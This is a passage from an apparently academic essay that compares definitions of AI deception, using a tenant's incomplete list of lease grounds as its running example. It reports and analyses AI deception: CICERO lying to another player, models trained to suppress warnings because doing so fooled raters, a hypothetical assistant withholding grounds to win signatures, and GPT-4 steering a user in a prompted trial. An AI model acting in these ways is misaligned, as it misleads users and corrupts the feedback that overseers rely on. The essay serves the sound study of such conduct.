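These verdicts depend on what earns points. Suppose the model gets an extra point when the reader feels sure that the list is complete, perhaps because confident readers give higher ratings. The answer without a warning then scores 10, and the answer with one scores 9. If the tenant would believe the list was complete either way, the answer with a warning would also score 10, so the belief counts as intended. The omission of the notice would then no longer be unintended, even though the text and the missing pages were the same as before. Whether training gives models such a preference is an empirical question.

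Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, had earlier chosen to define an *incentive to deceive* without requiring intention. Roughly, S has this incentive if its best policy influences T's decision only by affecting what T learns about some fact, and T acts differently than it would after observing that fact. The definition covers lies of omission and deception that occurs as a side effect. In one example, an AI rewarded only for accuracy reports a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, so the human can't tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. In another, an AI withholds an intelligence report that it has not seen itself. Ward and colleagues considered this breadth useful where safety is critical, but suggested that later work separate intentional from unintentional deception.

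### Testing real models

A language model does not come with a list of what earns it points, so the 2024 paper also gives a purely behavioural test. Let Γ(*M*) be the policy a system adopts in a situation *M*. The system intends the outcomes in *Y* if fixing them changes that policy:

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_{\pi|W}})$$

As before, *Y* and *W* must be as small as possible. The two definitions agree if the system always acts optimally when circumstances change, and departs from its usual policy only when doing so is strictly better.

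Ward and colleagues tried this test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the test, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

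In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

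The same problem would arise if a tester tried to hold the tenant's belief fixed by adding "I already know there are only nine grounds" to the question. The model might then add a caution simply because that sentence raised the subject of completeness. Because the answer changed, the test would wrongly indicate an intention to mislead in version 2. A few hand-picked conversations can illustrate the method but do not show how often it goes wrong, which is one reason other researchers look for deceptive mechanisms inside models.

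### Thormann's generalised beliefs and desires

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, looks for a definition that depends on a system's internal states but doesn't require it to have a mind. The basic notions are *g-belief* and *g-desire*, simplified versions of belief and desire. A system g-believes *p* and g-desires *q* if it has two states that meet these conditions:

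1. Together, the states function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is the case.
2. The states can vary separately, and changing either one to a sufficiently different content changes the behaviour they function to cause.

Here, the states have a "function" if a designer put them there for this effect or training preserved them because of it. A thermostat qualifies, since its temperature reading and its target can each vary and together they control the heating. A table doesn't, because it can't respond to anything. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight doesn't qualify either, because the information and the urge to flee always occur together.

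On Thormann's definition, a system *E* strategically deceives another agent *A* if and only if all of the following hold:

- **Clause 1:** *E*'s behaviour causes *A* to g-believe a false proposition *p*, or prevents *A* from coming to g-believe that *p* is false.
- **Clause 2:** *E* g-believes that *p* is false.
- **Clause 3a:** *E* g-desires that *A* g-believe *p*, or that *A* not g-believe that *p* is false.
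- **Clause 3b:** *E* g-believes that this behaviour will make *A* g-believe *p*.

The states in 3a and 3b must also cause the behaviour in the way that such states function to cause behaviour. If *A* is human, ordinary beliefs can replace *A*'s g-beliefs.

Let *p* be the proposition that the landlord has only nine grounds. Then the four versions come out as follows:

| | Version 1: cut off | Version 2: missing pages | Version 3: new law | Version 4: withheld |
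|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clause 1:** the tenant ends up with a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Clause 2:** the system g-believes there are more than nine | Possibly | No | No | Yes |
| **Clause 3a:** it g-desires the false belief | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Clause 3b:** it g-believes its answer will cause the false belief | No | No | No | Yes |

The second half of clause 1 lets an omission count even if the reader merely fails to learn something, which Mahon would not call deception. In other respects the definition is stricter than the causal account. Ward and colleagues require only that the deceiver not believe *p*, while Thormann requires a g-belief that *p* is false. So van Fraassen's speaker, who has no idea whether the bridge is safe, isn't a strategic deceiver. Nor is a model that writes "this is the complete list" with no information about whether it is. A general definition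 of deception that excluded such cases would seem too lenient, but Thormann offers this one only for the strategic kind.

Clause 3b also requires the system to represent the effect of its answer on the reader. Suppose training taught a model to drop warnings from every list because users disliked them. Thormann would treat this as a conditioned reflex, like an opossum playing dead. If the model dropped warnings only for readers likely to take a list as complete, that would be evidence of strategy. Thormann argues that definitions that don't require such internal states count mere errors as deception, but concedes that current evidence does not establish that language models have states that play the required causal role.

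### Whether language models have intentions at all

Some philosophers, including Goldstein and Lederman in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) and Cappelen and Dever in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), argue that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the ordinary sense. Thormann traces their argument to *interpretationism*, the view that an agent has a belief or desire if attributing it best explains the agent's behaviour. People naturally describe a chatbot as understanding a question or acknowledging a mistake, and sentences that avoid such words are awkward. Describing the model's internal numbers and token predictions is less useful for explaining its behaviour, just as describing a person's neurons is less useful for explaining what the person does.

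Critics reply that other explanations are at least as good. Bender and colleagues (2021) described language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns of wording from their training data. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) compared them to role players, so any intention would belong to the character, not the underlying model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) find it useful to describe models as having beliefs and intentions, but say that this can be much harder than for humans or animals. A change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

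A separate argument that machines have beliefs relies on patterns inside models that track whether a statement is true. Researchers find these patterns by training a second, simpler program to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that such patterns count as beliefs only to the extent that they are accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model to produce answers. Researchers still dispute how far the patterns meet these criteria.

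The parrot description fits poorly with the banana trial, in which GPT-4 changed its tactics in response to what the user said. Instability is a serious problem for the view that models have lasting intentions, but deceiving a tenant requires only an intention that lasts for one answer. The role-play objection is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4 got its goal from a prompt. However, an actor playing a swindler deceives nobody because the audience knows it is a play, whereas the tenant does not know that the assistant is playing a part and loses as much as they would to a real swindler.

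The verdict on versions 1 to 3 is the same whether or not models have intentions. If they have none, they did not intend to mislead the tenant. If they do, the best explanation of the list in version 2 is that the model reported the grounds it had. The dispute matters for version 4, because if models cannot intend anything, any deceiver must be a person, such as a developer who told the assistant to get signatures. In that case, if the assistant picked up the habit in training without anyone wanting it to, nobody deceived the tenant.

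*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without requiring intention, so that researchers can detect it without presupposing mental states. The survey still calls intention-based analyses essential where a system's goals are explicit or its reasoning suggests strategic manipulation.

### OpenAI's written rules

A developer can write rules about incomplete answers without deciding whether its models have intentions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, distinguishes *misaligned goals*, where the assistant pursues the wrong objective, from *execution errors*, where it understands the task but makes mistakes carrying it out. Version 4 involves a misaligned goal if the developer did not want the assistant to withhold anything, and versions 2 and 3 are closer to execution errors. The remedies OpenAI lists for execution errors include expressing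 uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

One rule in the document applies directly to the missing notice. If the assistant cannot fulfil an instruction, it "should be explicit about this". The rule does not mention intent, so an assistant that cannot list every ground, as the tenant asked, should say so, whether or not it would gain from misleading the tenant. The rule is in a section with *root* authority, so neither developers nor users can override it.

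But an assistant can be explicit only about a failure it can detect in time, which rules out version 1 and often version 2. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in long ChatGPT conversations, where the software drops part of the history and the user may not know which parts the model can still access.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" was added in August 2026. A duty to be clear about limits would not depend on an intention to mislead, so it could call for a general caution about recent laws even in version 3.

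## The view that a function of misleading is enough

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* hunt males of the genus *Photinus*. A *Photinus* male flashes as he flies, and a female of his own kind flashes back if she is ready to mate. A *Photuris* female can imitate this reply and eat the male when he lands. Biologists call this deception, although a firefly presumably has no intentions about what the male believes.

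A definition of deception that covers fireflies can't require intention, so it needs another way to exclude mistakes. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts higher-ranking monkeys from food. A capuchin that gives the alarm because it mistook something harmless for a predator misleads the group just as much. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe this as a dilemma for accounts of human deception. Accounts that don't require intention count errors as deception, and accounts that do require it exclude the firefly. Functional definitions are meant to avoid the dilemma by replacing intention with a condition that a firefly can meet. One proposal is that the sender benefits from the false belief (the *sender-benefit test*), and another is that the behaviour exists because it misleads (the *selected-function test*).

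### Benefit to the sender

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki gave a widely used version of the sender-benefit test in 2005. A signal is deceptive if:

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not the case.

In the firefly example, Y is the reply flash and X is the presence of a willing *Photinus* female. In the lease example, Y is the list of nine grounds, X is that there are no others, and the response is to stop looking.

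The philosopher Brian Skyrms put similar ideas into mathematics. The information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* depends on how far the message changes the probability of that state:

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

A message carries misinformation if it makes the actual state less probable or a false one more probable. Suppose half of all tenancy statutes have more than nine grounds, but only one in twenty does when the assistant lists nine without a warning. For a tenant whose statute has twelve, the list carries log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ −3.3 bits of information about the true state. The list therefore misinforms this tenant, even though such lists are right nineteen times in twenty. Silence can also count as a message, so the definition can cover the missing warning.

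Since honest mistakes also carry misinformation, Skyrms requires that messages of this type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. As Artiga and Paternotte present it, the sender benefits if

$$\pi_S(q, R(m)) > \pi_S(q, BR(q))$$

The left side is what the sender gets, in the actual state *q*, from the receiver's response to the message. The right side is what the sender would get if the receiver did what was best for itself given the truth. The *Photuris* female gets a meal if the male lands and nothing if he acts on the facts. Searcy and Nowicki leave out harm to the receiver, and so do the AI researchers who followed them.

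The word "systematically" is meant to exclude errors. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakes a bush for a leopard gains nothing from the call. But if misleading others regularly benefits the animal that does it, natural selection or learning can reinforce the behavior, so the false beliefs it causes are not accidental.

### A history of selection

Artiga and Paternotte argue that a definition of deception should refer to selection and not to a benefit for the deceiver, because deceiving can leave the deceiver worse off. In one experiment they cite, some people told lies that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else a lot. Spiteful lies can harm both sides. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal cases of this kind, but they describe an imaginary one. Some monkeys evolve the ability to spot an elusive predator and warn the group with the alarm for a different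 predator. The others flee in a way suited to that other predator, which is still better than staying put. The call deceives the listeners but helps them. It endangers the caller by drawing attention to it, but it could still spread if it saved enough of the caller's relatives.

Their alternative relies on *etiological function*, the effect that explains why something exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. They define a state as deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation, or of preventing someone from acquiring a piece of information, and it succeeds. The firefly's reply flash qualifies because it spread by luring males. Alarm calls spread because they were right about predators often enough, so a mistaken call is an error rather than deception. A designer's or speaker's intention can also supply a function,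 so the definition covers con artists too.

The philosopher Vladimir Krstić applies this idea to people. A behaviour M with a result F is deceptive if:

1. F is the (beneficial) result of M;
2. M produces F by misleading;
3. M has the function of misleading; and
4. partly because of this function, M contributes to someone's being misled.

Conditions 3 and 4 constitute deception, while conditions 1 and 2 explain why the behaviour exists. A hog-nosed snake plays dead, which keeps predators away by misleading them. If an animal that would never have attacked the snake also takes it for dead, conditions 3 and 4 hold and the snake has deceived that animal, even though the snake gains nothing.

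One of Krstić's human examples is the women of Renaissance Venice who used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils because they wanted to look beautiful. One modern hypothesis is that large pupils attract people because they suggest sexual arousal. If that is right, the practice worked by creating a false impression that the women knew nothing about. Krstić calls the women *deceptive* but not *deceitful*, because he reserves the second word for people who intend to mislead. A father who mistakenly tells his son that the keys are on the desk is neither, because people's habit of sincerely reporting what they believe does not exist to mislead anyone.

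Someone who thinks deception requires an intention will deny that the Venetian women deceived anybody. Krstić anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that rival theories of animal deception classify the case the same way. That reply is weak, since those theories don't require an intention either. His better argument is that people often feel tricked when they discover that a pleasing appearance was artificial, whatever the other person intended.

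Learning can give a trait a function, just as biological evolution can. Krstić adopts the philosopher Justin Garson's theory that a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it to multiply or persist better than its rivals. Connections between brain cells don't reproduce, but they can have functions on this theory because learning strengthens some and lets others fade. Reinforcement learning, a common stage in training language models, is similar. The model generates answers, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds that score well more likely. Leaving out warnings would have the function of misleading if answers without them scored well because they misled the people scoring them, but not if they scored well because they were short.

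### How AI researchers took over the idea

The political scientist Heather Roff gave an early statement of this view for AI in a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article titled *AI Deception*, a title also used by two later surveys. Roff argued that software agents can learn to hide information or give false information without understanding what deception is. One of her examples is a badly specified tax assistant that leaves income off a return to reduce the tax. She also questioned whether deception must benefit the deceiver, since that requirement might exclude a robot butler that kindly tells its owner "Very nice."

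In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues adopted Searcy and Nowicki's definition but added that what the receiver registers "may include the withholding of a signal". Searcy and Nowicki had excluded withholding because people mostly describe it as deceptive where they expect cooperation, and studies of animal signals usually concern rivals or potential mates, from whom nobody expects cooperation. Kenton and colleagues want AI systems to cooperate with people, so they count withholding. The tenant's case can meet the definition only with this addition, because the nine grounds are accurate and only the silence about the rest misleads.

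For Kenton and colleagues, benefit can mean a higher reward or a lower *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They use benefit to separate deception from error, so an untrue statement that doesn't benefit the system is a mistake. The distinction is useful because errors have countless causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all. But developers do choose what the system gets rewarded for, and can try to avoid rewarding it for misleading people. White lies still count as deception under this definition, because it doesn't depend on whether the receiver benefits.

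In their survey *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve "some outcome other than the truth". Their clearest examples come from games. Meta built a system called CICERO to play the strategy game Diplomacy. After an infrastructure failure took it offline for ten minutes, CICERO told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The survey's definition does not require a system to have literal beliefs or goals, but it excludes falsehoods that a system produces by accident.

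More surprisingly, Park and colleagues include language models that repeat popular misconceptions because they learned to imitate human writing. Imitating text is an outcome other than the truth, but the definition also requires the false belief to be a *means* to that outcome. A model imitates its training text equally well whether or not anyone believes the result, so the misconceptions look more like errors. So does the outdated list in version 3 of the lease example, where the model lists nine grounds because the texts it learned from list nine.

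Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, asks which systems can deceive. At a minimum, a system must be capable of behaviour that causes false beliefs, or prevents true ones, and that occurs *because* the false beliefs help achieve its goals. This combines the two tests, since the benefit must explain the behaviour. A system has goals, in Dung's undemanding sense, if describing it as having them helps explain or predict what it does. Systems that meet this minimum can differ along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness.

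Thormann objects that such definitions count honest mistakes as deception. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John on a Monday that it is Tuesday. He laughs at her, but believes her when she shows him the phone. His false belief serves her goal of not being laughed at, but she has plainly made a mistake, not deceived him. In the AI version, a model has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user this and convinces them by linking to a forum post, which helps it get good ratings.

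The selected-function test can handle both cases. Showing someone a calendar is a useful habit because calendars are usually right, and Mary would have done the same if hers had been right. Linking to sources would earn good ratings if every source were accurate. Both practices persist because they convince people, and in these cases they happen to convince someone of something false. The sender-benefit test has more trouble with Mary, because she gains more from John's mistake than she would from his knowing the date. It can exclude her only by requiring the gain to be systematic.

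### The signaller's own belief

The survey that the previous section drew on, *AI Deception* from 2025, gives a formal definition with three conditions:

1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
2. the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes; and
3. the receiver's belief is out of line with the *signaller's belief*, though it need not be false.

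Condition 3 is odd in a definition meant to avoid assumptions about mental states. It also differs from the survey's summary, where the test is whether the signal systematically causes *false* beliefs. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes there are twelve grounds and tells a tenant about only nine, concealing the other three to get a signature, when there are in fact nine. Under the formal conditions, the assistant deceives the tenant, even though the tenant has been told the exact truth. Mahon would call this a failed attempt to deceive.

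For knowledge gaps, condition 3 can decide the verdict. If the model in version 3 believes that there are nine grounds, its belief agrees with the tenant's, and the answer is not deceptive however much it earns. If the model has no belief about the number, the condition gives no clear result. Perhaps most realistically, the model has information that there were nine grounds when its training data ended, and also that legislatures change laws. Its belief would then be something like "nine, as of my training", while the tenant believes "nine, today". These beliefs differ, so the condition could be met, which means that a small change in how one describes the model's belief can reverse the verdict.

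The survey's discussion of hallucinations, meaning content that a model makes up, is more helpful because it relies on observable behaviour. A false output that results from an information gap is an error. If it happens to please users, it is an *incidentally beneficial error*, which is still not deception. It becomes deception when it behaves like a strategy, which the survey recognises by three signs:

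- the output becomes more likely as the gain from it increases;
- it recurs in similar contexts; and
- it really does change what the receiver believes and does, to the system's advantage.

Researchers could look for these signs in missing warnings without determining what the model believes. An assistant would lack the first sign if it omitted warnings equally often regardless of what it stood to gain.

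### The benefit test on the lease example

To apply the sender-benefit test to the lease answer, we need to know how the answer is scored, and the scores below are invented. Each row shows a different way of scoring the list of nine grounds out of ten points.

| How the answer earns points | No warning, reader thinks the list is complete | No warning, reader knows there are more | With a warning |
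|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rate how satisfied they are | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Readers rate only the items listed, and a program deducts points for length | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| A checker with the full statute gives credit for admitting gaps | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Leaving out the warning earns more in the first two rows, but only the first row passes the test. Skyrms's condition compares the reward when the reader responds to the message with the reward when the reader responds to the truth. The false belief adds three points in the first row but nothing in the second, where the answer gets 8 points whether or not the reader is wrong, and including the warning loses half a point only because it takes up space. One therefore has to show that a system earns more for answers without warnings because readers are mistaken, not just that it earns more for them.

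Under the selected-function test, even silence in the first row has the function of misleading only if training favoured it on *incomplete* lists because raters took those lists to be complete. Suppose instead that nearly all the lists in training were complete. Raters might then have preferred answers without warnings because the warnings were useless clutter, and the model's silence would persist because it usually gave readers a correct impression. The same silence in version 2 would be a misfire, like an alarm call at a harmless bush, and would not have the function of misleading.

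If training did work this way, the tenant's reaction would not matter. The tenant may never rate the answer, and the model may gain nothing from the conversation. Krstić's snake deceives animals that were never a threat to it, and a model with this habit would likewise deceive readers who have no influence on its training.

### Where the two tests disagree

Version 1 can count as deceptive by one test and not by the other. Suppose readers rate the answers, and a full list of twelve grounds would have scored 7 because the last three are alarming. The length limit cuts the list after item nine, the tenant takes it to be complete, and the answer scores 8. It would have scored 5 if the tenant had realised that grounds were missing. The accidental cut has benefited the system, so the answer is deceptive by Kenton and colleagues' definition, which does not include the word "systematically". By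 the selected-function test, however, the answer is an error, because the limit was there to save money and nothing in the system's history favoured cuts because they misled people.

Adding "systematically" helps only if it means that such cuts occur *because* they are beneficial, which amounts to the selected-function test. If it means only that such cuts are beneficial whenever they occur, that may well be true here, so version 1 would still be deception.

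Artiga and Paternotte consider a parallel case in which a sudden mutation makes part of an animal population misuse an existing signal. They call this a collective error, even if it benefits the animals, because the misuse did not spread because of its effects. It could become deception later if it persisted because of them. The length limit could change in the same way. Suppose a company lets an automated program try different limits and keep whichever gets the best ratings, and the program settles on a low one because readers rate cut lists highly when they look complete. The limit would now have the function of misleading, even if nobody at the company knew why it did well. The fault would lie in a software setting, and the model itself would be unchanged.

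The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose training taught a model to hide gaps because this fooled raters, and the company then changes its scoring to reward warnings but keeps the old model in use. Hiding gaps no longer benefits the model under the new scoring, but the model still has the habit because it misled people. The selected-function test calls the habit deceptive, which seems right, since the new scoring doesn't change the answer a tenant gets from the old model.

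### What it means for an AI to benefit

Food benefits a firefly, but it isn't obvious what benefits a language model. One answer is doing better on its training objective. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is easier to measure than the evolutionary fitness biologists rely on, because developers choose the objective. But training has several stages with different objectives. In the earliest, the model learns to predict existing text, and its loss depends only on how well its predictions match that text, so a reader's false belief can't lower it. Misleading people can benefit the model only when their reactions affect its score, as they do when people rate answers.

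A trained model may also pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. To allow for this, Kenton and colleagues suggest that one could instead define benefit by the objective the model appears to pursue in unfamiliar situations. The same answer can benefit the model under one definition but not the other, and an objective inferred from behaviour is open to the same disputes as an intention.

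The 2025 survey defines benefit much more broadly, to include potential, long-term or indirect gains such as continued use of the system. Almost any answer that a user likes could bring such a gain, so most unnoticed mistakes would benefit the system. The survey avoids counting most of them as deception only because it also requires a consistent pattern that training or optimisation has produced.

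Dung replies by attributing goals wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. This works well for CICERO, whose moves make sense if it is trying to win. It works less well for a list of nine grounds, because "tries to please readers" and "reports what its pages contain" predict the same list. Telling them apart would require cases where they predict different answers.

Artiga and Paternotte avoid the problem by leaving benefit out of the definition. They need to show only that a behaviour persisted because it misled people, not that the system benefited in any deeper sense. For AI, this replaces an unclear question about a model's interests with a difficult but ordinary one about its training. The selected-function test is the better version of the functional view for that reason, and because it doesn't count lucky accidents as deception. Its main drawback is that it is hard to apply, since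 two models could give identical answers and differ only in how they came to give them, and outsiders rarely have access to training records.

### The verdict on content and notice

By the selected-function test, the missing content and the missing notice can get different verdicts:

| | Missing content | Missing notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1: cut off** | Error | Error, unless the stop flag stays hidden because readers like cut lists that look complete |
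| **Version 2: missing pages** | Error | Deception only if training favoured silence about gaps because it misled people |
| **Version 3: new law** | Error | The same condition, applied to a caution about recent laws |
| **Version 4: withheld** | Deception | Deception |

In versions 1 to 3, whatever kept the three grounds out of the answer did not persist because it gave tenants false beliefs about leases, so the omissions are not deception on this view. The sender-benefit test would usually give the same result, although it can count version 1 as deception when a cut happens to benefit the sender.

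In version 2, an assistant would deceive the tenant if it omitted the warning because training rewarded answers that made raters falsely confident, but not if it omitted the warning because training penalised length. This would hold even if the two answers were identical and both left out the three grounds by accident.

On the functional view, the assistant in version 4 deceived the tenant if it picked up the habit of withholding grounds because signed leases earned it a higher reward. This would be deception in the same sense that the firefly deceives the male, whether or not models can have intentions.

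## The view that a misleading effect is enough

Under the effect-based definition, an answer deceives if it makes the reader's beliefs less accurate, whatever the cause. A tenant who complained of deception would therefore not need training records or evidence of intent.

Chisholm and Feehan gave the broadest definition of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, deception includes causing or merely *allowing* someone to have a false belief or lack a true one, whether or not anyone intended it. The lease answer fits this definition because it causes the tenant to believe there are only nine grounds and allows the tenant to remain unaware of the other three.

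The word "allow" makes this definition very broad. A neighbour who knows all twelve grounds and never mentions them allows the tenant to remain unaware of three. Under this definition, the neighbour has deceived the tenant too, unless "allow" implies knowing that the tenant needs the information.

### Mele's argument from ordinary usage

The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that ordinary English has a sense of "deceive" that requires no intention. People say "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", where "deceived" means "mistaken". Mele finds a corresponding active sense in the Oxford English Dictionary, "to cause to believe what is false", which people can do by accident. He once told his son, sincerely but wrongly, that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele concludes that he unintentionally deceived his son in the dictionary's sense.

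Krstić thinks that Mele made a mistake but did not deceive his son, and replies that the argument is missing a premise. "Deceived" can mean "mistaken", and people do cause false beliefs by accident. But to conclude that Mele deceived his son, the argument must also assume that deceiving is the same thing as causing a false belief. Krstić rejects this assumption because misperceiving and miscalculating also cause false beliefs but are not deception.

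The reply works against the part of the argument that relies on the passive. People can be deceived by poor light or by their own arithmetic, with no deceiver involved, so a tenant who says "I was deceived about the grounds" is not necessarily accusing anyone. The reply works less well against the dictionary, which records the active sense. Krstić can only answer, as Mahon does, that the dictionary's definition is too broad, and someone who shares Mele's sense of the word has no reason to agree.

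### Tarsney's definition for AI

A definition could also be justified by its usefulness, whether or not it matches ordinary speech. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes one meant to support stricter rules for AI. Under this definition, a statement, which can be a text of any length, is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs about that question further from those the reader would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*.

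Readers are in semi-ideal conditions if they have been shown all the available information relevant to the question and have had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Readers need not reason well or have unlimited time, so they may still draw the wrong conclusions from the information. The conditions are deliberately modest so that researchers could put people in roughly these conditions and find out what they believe.

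To avoid paternalism, Tarsney measures beliefs against this standard rather than directly against the truth. An AI designed to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that they would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. In practice, the developer or a regulator would also have to decide which beliefs were justified.

The definition ignores the AI's mental states, much as some consumer law ignores a seller's intent. One reason is that people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and would struggle to identify particular ones even if they agreed. Tarsney's main reason is that the danger comes from the effect. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney concedes that knowing a system's intentions could help predict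 when it will mislead people, since a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances.

Tarsney also argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. Society tolerates a car maker that advertises its own safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Buyers expect this and can allow for it, and people are about equally persuasive, which limits the harm. AI systems can produce such material in enormous quantities and tailor it to each reader, and they may become far more persuasive than people. Users may also trust them more than they trust people. Tarsney says he relies on navigation apps so heavily that one could easily route him past particular billboards.

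These reasons apply only partly to unintended omissions. Scale and trust make an accidental gap more harmful, because millions of tenants might read the same incomplete list and few would check it. But the worry about superhuman persuasion is about systems that choose their words for their effect, and no system does that in versions 1 to 3.

### The lease example in numbers

Applying the definition requires measuring the tenant's belief before they read the answer, after they read it, and when they have full information. The table below uses invented probabilities and also includes an answer with the notice "this list may not be complete".

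| How likely the tenant thinks it is that… | Before reading | After nine grounds, no notice | After nine grounds, with notice | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there are no more than nine grounds | 30% | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| the landlord can end the tenancy to redevelop (an omitted ground) | 25% | 5% | 25% | 99% |
| the landlord can end the tenancy over unpaid rent (a listed ground) | 80% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

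On the number of grounds, the tenant starts 28 percentage points from the fully informed belief and ends 88 points from it, so the answer without a notice is deceptive with respect to that question. Tarsney suggests Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, for more complicated cases. If *p* is the tenant's probability and *q* the fully informed one, it is

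$$D = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This rises from about 0.4 bits before reading to 3.1 bits afterwards, which gives the same verdict.

The answer is also deceptive about redevelopment, which it never mentions. The tenant thought redevelopment might be a ground and took its absence from the list as evidence that it wasn't. The same answer is informative about unpaid rent.

When the answer includes the notice, no belief in the table becomes less accurate, even though the three grounds are still missing. Under Tarsney's definition, the fault is therefore the missing notice. Missing content makes an answer deceptive only when the reader draws a false conclusion from its absence. This makes the definition narrower than Chisholm and Feehan's, which also counts leaving someone ignorant as deception.

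None of these numbers depends on how the system produced the list. The tenant sees the same words, starts from the same beliefs, and would reach the same view with full information, whether the software cut the answer short, the pages never arrived, the law was too new, or the assistant was trying to get a signature. On this view, the answer in all four cases is deceptive about whether the list is complete.

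The list might not change a particular tenant's beliefs. A tenant whose friend had already insisted that there were nine grounds might be 95% sure of that both before and after reading. Tarsney's phrase "tends to" covers this case, because the list would still make most readers' beliefs less accurate.

### Measuring what happens to beliefs

Tarsney suggests testing AI systems by taking these three measurements on real people across many questions. But testing even one model properly would take thousands of hours of human work. Tarsney therefore proposes *defensive systems*, AI programs that check other systems' statements and add missing context. Such a program could add the notice to the lease answer without determining why it was missing.

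Simulating the reader also saves labour. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one language model talk to another that played a trusting listener, while a separate model estimated what the listener believed at each stage. The four tasks were a seller describing a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents bargaining over a set of items. Each of the first three involved five facts that could be true or false.

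Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is the change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of things the speaker said:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, *b*₀ and *b*ₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and the distance is the number of facts the listener has wrong. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. In one conversation, a buyer began with two false beliefs about a house and had none after three honest replies from the seller, so the score was (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. Unlike Tarsney, the researchers compare beliefs with the truth, which is easy here because the house is fictional and they chose the facts about it.

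Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements and 0.67 for a count of replies that a model judged deceptive. This is some evidence that people have effects in mind when they call a conversation deceptive, although the sample was small.

The study's findings about how often models deceive are harder to interpret. Eight older models that were not told to deceive had an average belief misalignment of 0.41, after scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, so if the rescaling was linear, a listener whose beliefs had not changed would score about 0.67, and a score of 0.41 would mean that the listener had become better informed. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of turns, matches the average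 count of replies judged deceptive. That count does not measure effects, because the researchers asked the judging model whether each reply was *intended* to deceive.

### Whether the measure registers omissions

Abdulhai and colleagues' measure registers omissions poorly, although they present its handling of omission as a strength. In their mathematical model, the listener updates only on facts that the speaker mentions, so an omission has no effect on the listener's beliefs. In the experiments, the model that estimates beliefs can take omissions into account, but the score still counts only changes in belief. It doesn't rise when the speaker fails to correct something the listener already had wrong.

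In the researchers' own example, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has no full team and has not yet helped 100 children. The researchers attribute the conversation's score of 0.25 to these omissions. But according to the beliefs they list, the donor was wrong about both facts from the start. The score comes from two other beliefs that changed at the last measurement, when the donor supposedly stopped believing in a community kitchen that the worker had described throughout. That looks more like an error in estimating the donor's beliefs than an effect of the omissions.

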